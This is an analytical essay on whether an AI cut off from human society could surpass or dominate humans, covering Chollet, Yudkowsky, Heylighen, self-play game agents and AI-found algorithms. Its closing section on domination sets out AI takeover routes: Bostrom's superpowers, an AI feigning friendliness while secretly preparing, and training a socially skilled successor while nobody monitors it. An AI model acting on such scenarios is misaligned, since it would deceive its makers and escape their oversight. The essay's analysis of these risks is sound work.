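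Yudkowsky argues that even if Chollet is right about the children, his conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow. The visual part of the human brain does not develop well without visual input. Human ancestors grew up with light, so evolution did not select for brains that could learn to see without it. They also grew up around other people, so a child's mental development could come to depend partly on company. Isolation may therefore greatly harm a human child without showing whether engineers could build a mind that develops differently.

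### The case against the clever lone machine

Chollet's essay applies the human evidence to AI. He argues that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and culture, and that it achieves little without the other parts: "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He also argues that exceptionally intelligent people don't gain exceptional control over the world, and that no individual could build an AI without a civilisation. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably be no more capable than a smart person today, and that it could not design an AI better than itself.

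In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) draws a more modest conclusion from a similar idea. She argues that human dominance does not come solely from individual intelligence, so it may be wrong to assume that superhuman AI systems would inevitably outcompete people. To dominate humans, an AI would have to gain lasting control over billions of people who have armies, laboratories and libraries, and being cleverer than any one of them might not be enough.

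In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. He writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and no more energy would be available. People might then improve their technology more quickly, but they would still run into physical limits.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that any feasible AGI will be a composite system with humans in the loop, a view close to Heylighen's idea of a network of people and machines. They reason that humans nearly always solve problems with help from tools or colleagues. This is a good reason to expect that a capable AI would also use help, but it doesn't show that the help must come from humans.

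### Yudkowsky's reply

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that all humans have much the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so the limited worldly power of geniuses is weak evidence about a machine mind that differed from ours by that much. He adds that someone applying Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees could conclude that humans will never walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees aren't building rockets.

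The comparison with chimpanzees is less decisive than it looks, because humans have far more accumulated culture as well as different brains. Chollet gives the example of a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and little knowledge to draw on. Such a person could not have built a rocket either. Getting to the Moon took both a rich culture, which the prehistoric person lacked, and a brain that could absorb it, which a chimpanzee would lack even in a library. An AI trained on human knowledge might have both.

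Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. Human masters learn from other masters and from a vast store of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games, and within three days it was far better than any human. So a single system can sometimes go far beyond what human civilisation has achieved with great effort. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks this can't happen in AI design needs to explain why that problem is different.

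Vinding notes that the related program AlphaZero succeeded quickly after many people had spent years developing its algorithm and decades developing the hardware. People had to build AlphaZero, but they didn't have to teach it Go. A stronger objection is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while science and politics don't.

Yudkowsky also doubts that groups of humans are as powerful as their size suggests. Garry Kasparov once won a single chess game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the slowness and low bandwidth of human speech, which make it hard to combine many brains into a better one. But one game is weak evidence, and Kasparov had himself learned from generations of earlier players.

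Superhuman AI need not be solitary. Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between one system and a hundred that pursue goals coherently together. He also remarks that humanity taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". If humans could build a culture without teachers from another species, perhaps AIs could too. This argument doesn't challenge premise 1, but it does challenge premise 2, that the interaction must be with humans.

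Yudkowsky says he is only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. His examples show that Chollet has not ruled out a powerful lone AI, but they don't show that such an AI is likely.

### One route to intelligence or the only route

Social learning may well have been essential to the evolution of human intelligence, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system needs it. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never gave animals steel bones or wheels, because no easy series of small changes leads to them, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. To extend premise 1 from humans to AI, a defender has to show that the reasons humans needed one another also apply to machines.

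Several of those reasons come from human biology. The available food limits how large a brain a person can support. People are born without the previous generation's knowledge, forget some of what they learn and eventually die. Skills pass between people slowly and with errors. Dividing knowledge among many people and passing it on is a good way to cope with these limits. AI has limits too, such as the cost of chips and electricity, but developers can copy a trained model exactly, including everything it has learned.

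Other reasons for needing company may apply to any mind. A reasoner can be wrong without being able to detect it, and a critic who thinks differently may notice the mistake. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that variety helps a society innovate, and that too much contact can reduce variety by leading everyone to copy the same things. A lone AI, or a thousand identical copies of it, might be limited by the same lack of variety. This seems a better reason to think AI would need company than anything about primate brain size. But the company would have to be different from the AI, and would not necessarily have to be human.

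### Inheriting culture by reading it

Chollet's jungle is also the wrong comparison for today's AI systems, which developers train on an enormous amount of human culture. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that people can now learn by observation and imitation without direct interaction, such as by watching a video. Only what they call interactive learning requires everyone to take part at the same time.

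Reading can provide some of the benefits that Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute to social contact. They argue that exposure to a wide range of ideas helps innovators. Their example is Einstein, whose work at a patent office included devices for synchronising time, a subject that later appeared in his thought experiments. A model trained on texts from every field has encountered a wider range of ideas than anyone could in a lifetime of conversation, but it may still be worse than a good scientist at seeing which of those ideas belong together.

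Reading also leaves out some of what people know. People learn some skills without being aware of it. A potter, for example, may be unable to describe how the clay should feel, and an apprentice may learn it only by working beside her. People can also benefit from a practice without knowing why it works. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes evidence that people at best partly understand the causes behind most things they deal with. An AI that learns from their explanations will have the same gaps.

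An AI might fill some of these gaps with video, sensors and its own experiments. For others, it might need people to show it what to do, at least for a while. Premise 1 requires that an AI could not surpass humans without certain human knowledge, not just that this knowledge is hard to acquire alone. An AI that never learned to throw a good pot might still be far better than people at designing drugs or writing software.

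## Whether an AI cut off from human society could surpass humans

Cutting an AI off from human society could mean ending its contact with living people after it has learned from their writing, or never giving it anything from people beyond, say, the rules of a game. Premise 1 of the social dependence argument, that surpassing humans requires capabilities that come from social interaction, suggests that isolation would hold an AI back in either case. Francis Heylighen argued for this in detail in his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper about the singularity, and AI systems have since provided tests of several steps in his argument.

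### Heylighen's argument

Heylighen argues against the idea of a brain in a vat, a mind that makes itself more intelligent while sealed off from the world. He sees intelligence as continuous interaction with an environment, not calculation inside a head. A cook, for example, doesn't need a complete theory of sauces, because she can taste a sauce, add salt and taste it again. A brain in a vat has no such feedback to help it correct its mistakes.

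An agent also needs values to pick out what is important from the endlessly many things it could notice or change. A cook, for example, has to know to judge a dish by its taste and not by the pattern of bubbles. Heylighen argues that human values come from a biological and cultural history. People evolved to feel hunger and pain, and they learned from their culture to care about things like an elegant proof. A program without such a history would have trouble telling whether a change was an improvement.

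Heylighen then considers a closed system that keeps improving itself. He expects it to converge to a fixed point, a state that the process no longer alters. His example is taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 65,536, the results are 256, 16, 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, getting ever closer to 1. After n steps, a starting number x has become

x^(1/2ⁿ)

Repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number shrinks its exponent towards zero, so the result approaches 1, and the square root of 1 is 1. By analogy, a program that worked only on itself might make some early gains and then run out of changes to make.

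He concludes that superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network of people and machines. This supports premise 1. It also supports premise 2, that the interaction must be with humans, because the network includes people.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, designers can provide both. They could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment, although he grants that this simulation might take more resources than simulating the brain alone.

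Chalmers finds Heylighen's point about values intriguing because a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Heylighen's only reason for expecting an AI to lack values is that values require a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI that has such an environment.

The reply is stronger against premise 2 than against premise 1. An AI surrounded by other intelligent systems has company, though not human company. And if engineers copied the simulated culture from records of human life, the AI would still depend on cultural inheritance.

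Chalmers also answered the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of improvements reaches a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers pointed out that his argument defines each generation of AI as better than the previous one by at least some fixed amount, so the improvements cannot keep shrinking toward zero. A critic can still doubt that each generation will be able to produce such a successor, but needs a reason other than the mathematics of shrinking improvements.

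The square root example is also less general than Heylighen's argument needs. Repeatedly squaring 2 gives 4, 16, 256 and so on, without limit. Even a process that does converge may converge to a very high value. Suppose each step takes the square root and then multiplies it by 1,000. Starting from 100, the results are 10,000, 100,000, about 316,000 and so on, approaching 1,000,000. If 100 stood for human ability, this process would level off at 10,000 times the human level. Heylighen may be right that closed systems stop improving, but they could stop below human ability or far above it.

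### How the argument has fared since 2012

Language models, which are trained mainly on text, converse well enough that judges often take them for people. This contradicts Heylighen's view that intelligence requires continuous interaction through a body, which implies that such systems should not have got far with language or common sense. In 2026, a language model without human input also solved problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades, whereas his conclusion implied that no machine working by itself would do superhuman intellectual work.

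The emphasis on bodies has held up better for physical work. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) write that AI has progressed rapidly in digital domains, but a household robot that could help many different people in many different homes is still science fiction.

The point about values is also partly right. A system that learns needs some standard of success, and so far people have provided it, though they may have to do so only once. The standard for a chess program is little more than "checkmate wins", and people don't have to supply it again as the program learns.

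Heylighen is also right that an agent is a poor judge of its own work. It needs a check that it can't sway by argument. But that check doesn't have to be a person, and for some tasks it can be a short computer program.

### How self-play works

The clearest cases of learning without people come from self-play, training in which an AI improves by playing against or with copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, the program from the AI company DeepMind that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, started by playing random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it also outperformed a stronger version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

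Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. The program then searches ahead through many possible continuations. This gives it a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the first because it takes the consequences into account. The program plays both sides of the game this way until it ends in a win, draw or loss, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

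(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The first term is large when the forecast of the result was wrong. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The network thus learns to reach at a glance the conclusions that previously took a search, and the next search starts from better judgements. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the program always has a rival at its own level.

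AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It considered about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Silver and colleagues also looked at the 12 chess openings that people play most often online. AlphaZero had discovered all of them by itself and played each one frequently during training. In this small domain, a machine recovered part of the knowledge that human players had built up and passed down over centuries.

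People still had to build the program and give it the rules. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each game, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Why no human opponent is necessary

A program can beat people without ever having played against one because of a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

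Let u(s, t) be a player's average score with strategy s against an opponent's strategy t. For each strategy, the player can work out the worst score that any opponent could inflict. A minimax strategy, s*, is one that makes this worst score as high as possible. If we call that score V, then

u(s*, t) ≥ V for every opposing strategy t.

"Every" includes all human strategies and those nobody has thought of yet. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which ties on average against anyone. This guarantees a minimum average score but doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent, since it also only ties on average with somebody who always plays rock.

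Self-play leads towards such strategies because each copy learns to exploit the other's weaknesses. If neither copy could do better by changing only its own strategy, the two are in a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, any strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium is also a minimax strategy, so a program that learns one by playing itself is also protected against opponents it has never played. In chess or Go, V is an even score if the players take each side equally often, and a program that had found a minimax strategy would never do worse than that on average.

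Human mistakes only help such a program. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an AI picks the branch of a game where it expects to get 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human opponent makes a mistake and the AI gets 7.

Trained programs only approximate minimax play, and the gap can be large. The best demonstration comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and all move at once. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, far too many to examine individually. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA, trained entirely by self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for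 luck, even though the players had been allowed unlimited practice against it beforehand. Yet a second program, trained to exploit DORA's weaknesses, beat it 90.5% of the time. DORA's play was therefore superhuman but far from perfect, which the matches against humans had not revealed.

### Which side of the road

The guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate. For example, suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road. Each driver keeps to the left or the right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't.

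| Score for both drivers | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two populations of AI drivers learn by self-play on separate islands. By chance, more drivers on the first island start out on the left. Keeping left scores better there, so the habit spreads until everyone does it. On the second island, everyone ends up keeping right. Drivers score 1, the maximum, when they meet others from their own island, so neither population has any reason to change. When drivers from different islands meet, both score 0.

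Both habits are Nash equilibria, since a driver who switched sides alone would do worse. But in this game, that only means each habit works with partners who share it. More training on the same island won't help, because there is nothing left to improve there, and neither would greater intelligence. The best average score a driver can guarantee with an unknown partner is ½, by choosing a side at random, while any local driver scores 1.

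An outsider's chance of guessing every convention correctly shrinks as the number of conventions grows. If working together depends on 20 independent conventions with two options each, that chance is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576).

The outsider lacks information, and it may not need company to get it. It can learn which side of the road to use from a glance at the traffic or a line in a driving manual, as long as the manual is up to date. Sweden moved from the left to the right overnight in September 1967, and anyone relying on a Swedish manual from the year before would have driven on the wrong side. So cooperation with people gives a defender of premise 2 a reason, which the argument otherwise lacks, why an AI might need continuing contact with humans, though that contact might only involve watching them.

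### Seven players at a Diplomacy board

The full version of Diplomacy has seven players, who still compete but must form temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" form, they cannot talk. For two players to attack a third together, one must order an attack and the other must order support for exactly that attack, so allies who expect different plans get nothing done.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a DORA agent from scratch for this version too. They tested it in games between one copy of one agent and six copies of another. One of the other agents, SearchBot, had learned from human games. Another started with a network trained on human games and then improved through self-play. If all seven players were equally good, each would score about 14.3%.

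| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human start plus self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human start plus self-play | 0.5% |
| Human start plus self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was superhuman in the two-player game but slightly below average in a group whose other members played more like humans. SearchBot did much worse than that in a group of DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA had learned to play well within an equilibrium very different from the human one, much as a country's drivers can all keep left instead of right.

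Neither of the two separately trained DORAs did well among copies of the other. An agent that learns alone may therefore have trouble in any society other than the one it trained in, whether its members are people or machines. For the same reason, a human-style player has no advantage when the others follow different conventions, as SearchBot's 1.1% illustrates.

The agent that started from human games and then trained by self-play did best against SearchBot, so in this game it helped to learn human conventions first and then improve on them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a successor that relies more on human play. It begins by imitating human play, and a fixed model of that play keeps it from drifting too far from it throughout training.

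### Cooking with strangers

In a fully cooperative game, the partners share one score. Carroll and colleagues adapt their earlier example to this case. An AI chooses the branch where it expects the pair to get 8 points, but its human partner makes a mistake and they get 1. Human mistakes, which would help the AI in chess, here lower its score as much as the person's.

Partners that train together may also develop signals that outsiders can't understand. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human would immediately understand.

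Their own experiment used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs share a kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a dish. Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent in five kitchens. Two kinds had trained only with other AI agents, and the third had trained with a model that imitated human players. The third kind did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

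In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the task. People had no such preference. The agents kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way, much like in the driving example. People also learned to work around the agents' habits, which may be why the agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated human that couldn't adapt.

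Researchers then looked for ways to prepare an agent to work with people without using human data. In one approach, called fictitious co-play, the agent trains with AI partners that have different habits and levels of skill, from beginners to fully trained agents. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes a test of this approach with 114 people.

Training with varied AI partners prepares an agent only for the habits that AI partners are likely to develop. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup for the same reward, so partners that train for the highest score make onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out that a person may dislike onions. An agent trained by fictitious co-play spoiled such a player's tomato soup.

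But later methods have narrowed the gap. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people played with agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. An agent trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner, though with so few players the difference was barely statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a population of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to cooperate with members of that population. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner's next move.

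Seventy-three people played with this agent and five earlier kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent earned the highest scores, and players rated it the most adaptable, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the earlier kinds had. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training in many kitchens might force agents to learn more general ways of cooperating.

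None of the rivals learned from human data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much human data would have added. *Overcooked* is also an easy test, because much of what matters in a kitchen, such as not blocking the way to the pot, follows from the layout. Many human conventions, such as the English word for "onion", are arbitrary, so an agent could practise in any number of kitchens without discovering them.

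### Mathematics with nobody to persuade

An AI can do some kinds of work without cooperating with anybody. Mathematics is an example, because a proof is correct whether or not people like it, and a computer can check it.

In computer science, the 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes on the order of n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and its standard method takes about n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from about two years earlier, which record a widespread belief that no algorithm could reduce either exponent by any fixed amount. Researchers had used these beliefs to argue that many other problems must be hard.

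In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) prove both beliefs false by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, since going by the exponents alone, a list of a billion numbers would take less than 2% fewer steps. But the result is a large theoretical advance, because decades of research on these problems had produced only smaller kinds of improvement.

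Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee exploring open problems in cryptography asked an internal research version to verify and improve some constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem. The session produced 16 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) with no human input. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote their paper, another internal model verified its main results in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

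The algorithm relies on a shortcut in multiplying tables of numbers. Both problems reduce to multiplying a tall, thin table by a short, wide one when only some entries in the result are needed. Suppose the tall table has N rows and D columns, and about N²/√D entries are needed. Calculating them one at a time takes about N²√D operations, since each entry needs D multiplications. The best methods for calculating the whole result take about N² operations, because they also produce the unneeded entries. Claude started from a fast method for the whole result and left out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. This takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, which is fewer than it would take just to write down the whole result.

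A second result of this kind came soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, and the hypothesis is a conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found an algorithm whose time grows more slowly than that, and Lean has confirmed the proof. The paper's page lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

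These results count strongly against any version of premise 1 that requires social interaction during the work. Claude had no colleagues to criticise its drafts, and it didn't need social skill to have Lean verify the proof. People mattered more once the result existed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it and made it readable, and other researchers could then build on it. Chan, Itakura and colleagues soon found a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of any odd number of terms above three (*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, 2026). These researchers formed the kind of network Heylighen had in mind, but only after the discovery.

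### What the models owe to human writing

Claude worked alone but drew on other researchers' published work. The fast multiplication method it adapted comes from a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and APSP into problems about triangles in networks, and how to turn those into the multiplication task. They had meant to show that the multiplication task was hard, but when it turned out to be easier than expected, the same reasoning gave a way to solve 3SUM and APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The 3-SAT paper lists 92 references.

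A defender of premise 1 can reasonably argue that all of this depended on society. The same model, alone in Chollet's jungle with no mathematics to read, would be very unlikely to refute a conjecture about shortest paths. But the model depended on inherited culture, which it had already received before the session began. It could use Coppersmith's method just as well if it never spoke to another mathematician.

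An AI might also do without the cultural inheritance, as AlphaZero did in chess. Mathematics resembles a game in some ways, since Lean has fixed rules and either accepts or rejects every attempted proof. But those rules don't indicate which theorems are worth proving, so a machine could produce correct proofs forever without establishing anything of interest. Heylighen's point about values therefore applies here. Claude's session suggests how a model can get past this difficulty. Claude had instructions to improve some cryptographic constructions and ended up with something much more important, perhaps because human writing on the subject is full of clues about which problems matter. Its sense of what is important would then come from culture, as Heylighen said it must, but Claude acquired it without spending a lifetime among mathematicians.

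AlphaZero surpassed people without human examples, but only in games with complete rules, while Claude surpassed them on open research problems after learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Neither surpassed humans in an open-ended field without learning from them, so premise 1 remains plausible if it means only that an AI must start from existing human knowledge to do so. In that form, the premise gives living people very little protection, because an AI can keep a copy of that knowledge.

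Being cut off would also harm an AI's work more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, the disadvantage could be close to zero. In chemistry, the AI would need a laboratory, because reasoning alone can't establish whether a compound is poisonous, but instruments and robots might be enough. Isolation would do the most harm in work that depends on how people respond, such as running an election campaign or setting the price of a new product. An AI with an excellent archive could do this work well at first, but its knowledge would go out of date as people changed, and it would have to observe them again to update it.

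## Whether dominating humans requires social skill

A ruler seems to need the agreement of many people. Kings and dictators have always depended on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks who could have refused to follow orders, and winning those people over took persuasion, bargaining and deceit. If all domination works this way, an AI without social skill could surpass humans at research such as mathematics, where being right doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, and still be unable to control them. Premise 1 of the social dependence argument, that surpassing humans requires capabilities that come from social interaction, would then hold in a narrower form, as a claim about dominating people.

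### Ruling people and getting rid of them

Suppose a rich stranger wants control of a valley full of farmers. She could become their lord and make them work her fields and pay her rent. She could also dam the river and flood them out, grow the same crops more cheaply elsewhere until nobody buys theirs, or poison the wells. Only the first plan needs the farmers' obedience, although the others might need obedience from somebody else, such as the engineers who build the dam.

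Ruling is a social relation because it consists partly of the ruled people's obedience, and it ends if enough of them stop obeying. Outcompeting people means beating them in some contest, usually for customers, so it depends on the customers' choices rather than the losers'. Displacing people means taking over the land, jobs or offices they hold, which doesn't require them to do anything, and neither does destroying them.

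Domination here means lasting control that people can no longer reverse, and it can come from ruling people or from displacing them. If a stranger owns the only dam above a valley, she decides whether the farmers there eat, even if she never speaks to them. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Of these, only enslavement requires people to obey.

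Philosophers disagree about whether domination has to be social. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still dominated, and the master doesn't need to be charming to keep that capacity. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), adds that the victims must depend on a social relationship with whoever holds the arbitrary power. On Lovett's account, an AI that controlled the water supply and took no notice of people might be more like a drought than a tyrant, though the people without water would be no better off.

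### Why human rulers need support

The best-known argument that rulers need willing helpers comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) distinguishes power, which arises when people act together and so always requires many of them, from violence, which relies on implements and can, up to a point, work without many people. A robber with a knife can make one victim obey instantly, but nobody could run a country that way.

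Arendt's main evidence is revolutions. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, yet rebels sometimes win, because the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals, and Arendt notes that he won their support with concessions rather than commands. Slaves always outnumbered slaveholders, who relied on "the organized solidarity of the masters". Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and an occupying army soon looks for local collaborators to govern on its behalf.

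Arendt made one exception for robot soldiers, which she wrote would eliminate the human factor and could let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. In *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, Berkowitz (2022) takes this to mean that AI and drones would greatly help authoritarian regimes that rely on violence instead of political power.

Robot soldiers could put down an uprising, but a ruler would still need people to keep the country running. Arendt thought that Stalin's successors relaxed his terror because they saw that continuing it would paralyse the country, even though it was an excellent safeguard against revolt. If other machines did the farming, mining and repairs, paralysis among the human population would no longer matter to the ruler. The need to avoid paralysis therefore protects people for as long as whoever controls the machines still relies on human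 work.

A leader can also have support without the social skill to win it. An heir can inherit a loyal army, and soldiers may follow a general with little charm if he pays them on time. People might likewise support an AI system because they already depend on it.

### Bostrom's six capabilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists six capabilities, which he calls superpowers, that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that a capability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so being better at hacking than any single hacker would not be enough.

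| Capability | Use in gaining control | Need for social skill |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Low, if it already has computing power |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Moderate, because the opposition includes people |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and gaining support | Total, by definition |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure | Low against software, high where a person has to be fooled |
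| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance | Low for design, higher while people run the laboratories and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else | Low in automated trading, high in managing staff or selling to the public |

Strategising is the hardest to assess. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, summarises it as using techniques such as game theory, cognitive psychology and simulation to improve the chances of reaching a goal. A chess program doesn't need the psychology, because a minimax strategy works against any opponent. But a struggle for control of a country has many players, who form alliances and change sides. It is more like seven-player Diplomacy, in which DORA, which learned without human data, did slightly worse than average among players with more human habits. An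 AI could ignore how people would react only if it were so far ahead that their reactions made no difference.

One stage of Bostrom's takeover scenario depends heavily on social skill. An AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement and acquires any superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only at the end. An AI that was bad at pretending might reveal its intentions while preparing, when its makers could still stop it.

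Bostrom argues that an AI strong in one capability can use it to acquire others. For example, an AI that excels at AI research could build social skills for itself. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* writes that an AI with extraordinary social skill could get human researchers to improve it, and that one that made or stole enough money could probably get the same help with only ordinary social skill.

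Some of these conversions look harder than others. An AI can test a faster algorithm on its own hardware, but it needs evidence about people to learn what a particular nation finds insulting. Human writing contains an enormous amount of such evidence, and today's models got most of their social skill from it. So an AI that was very good at engineering but very bad with people could probably train a more socially skilled successor if it had a large collection of human writing, plenty of computing power and nobody checking what it was training. If its makers withheld the writing or the computing power, or monitored its training, its lack of social skill could last much longer.

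The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether intelligence brings power. Bostrom attributes humanity's position to a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect, and suggests that a supercomputer may be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. This is a good reason not to infer power from intelligence alone, but it applies less to an AI with the capabilities on Bostrom's list, because elephants can't invent weapons, break into computers or earn money.

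### A brilliant researcher that is bad with people

An AI that outdid every human laboratory in biology, engineering and software, but couldn't tell a convincing lie or recognise one, would at first need people to build and test its designs, and permission to use equipment. It would also need its makers' trust, which it would soon lose if its aims conflicted with theirs and it couldn't hide the conflict.

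Its owners might do the social work for it, though. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence would speed up all future military innovation, and that the only nation to have it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They also warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Generals and officials would provide the money, secrecy and orders, so the AI would only have to invent things.

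In that case, people would be dominating other people with an AI's help. For the AI itself to dominate, its owners would have to lose the ability to overrule it or manage without it. That could happen without any scheming. A government at war might give the system control of more and more weapons and factories because each step brought an advantage, and then find that it couldn't safely take any of them back.

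Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a case for AI risk that does not rely on superhuman manipulation, advanced nanotechnology or runaway self-improvement. It assumes that the AI has a harmful goal, and that its advantages are speed, memory and planning. The essay compares this AI to a version of Google whose employees communicate telepathically, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than a normal person. It argues that such an organisation could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

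The AI in the essay still has plenty of social skill, because it is assumed to manipulate people as well as the best human con artist. It would start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people online. Eventually it would have to find a way to give orders to humans, and plausibly build robots. In 17th-century London, the same AI might achieve very little. So the essay supports the view that a dangerous AI wouldn't need superhuman social skill, but not the view that it could do without social skill.

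Nintil also doubts that superhuman persuasion would achieve as much as people fear. Hitler was an exceptional speaker, but he also exploited a national humiliation that Germans already felt. The essay argues that no amount of persuasive skill could have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Karnofsky considers an AI that is no more capable than a person working remotely from a computer. Its advantage would come from numbers. Training a large AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has trained one has the hardware to run many copies:

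number of copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation needed to run one copy for a year

Using another researcher's estimates for an AI system developed around 2036, Karnofsky calculates that several hundred million copies could run. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money, they could pay for hardware to run more copies. They could also look for ways to run each copy on less hardware.

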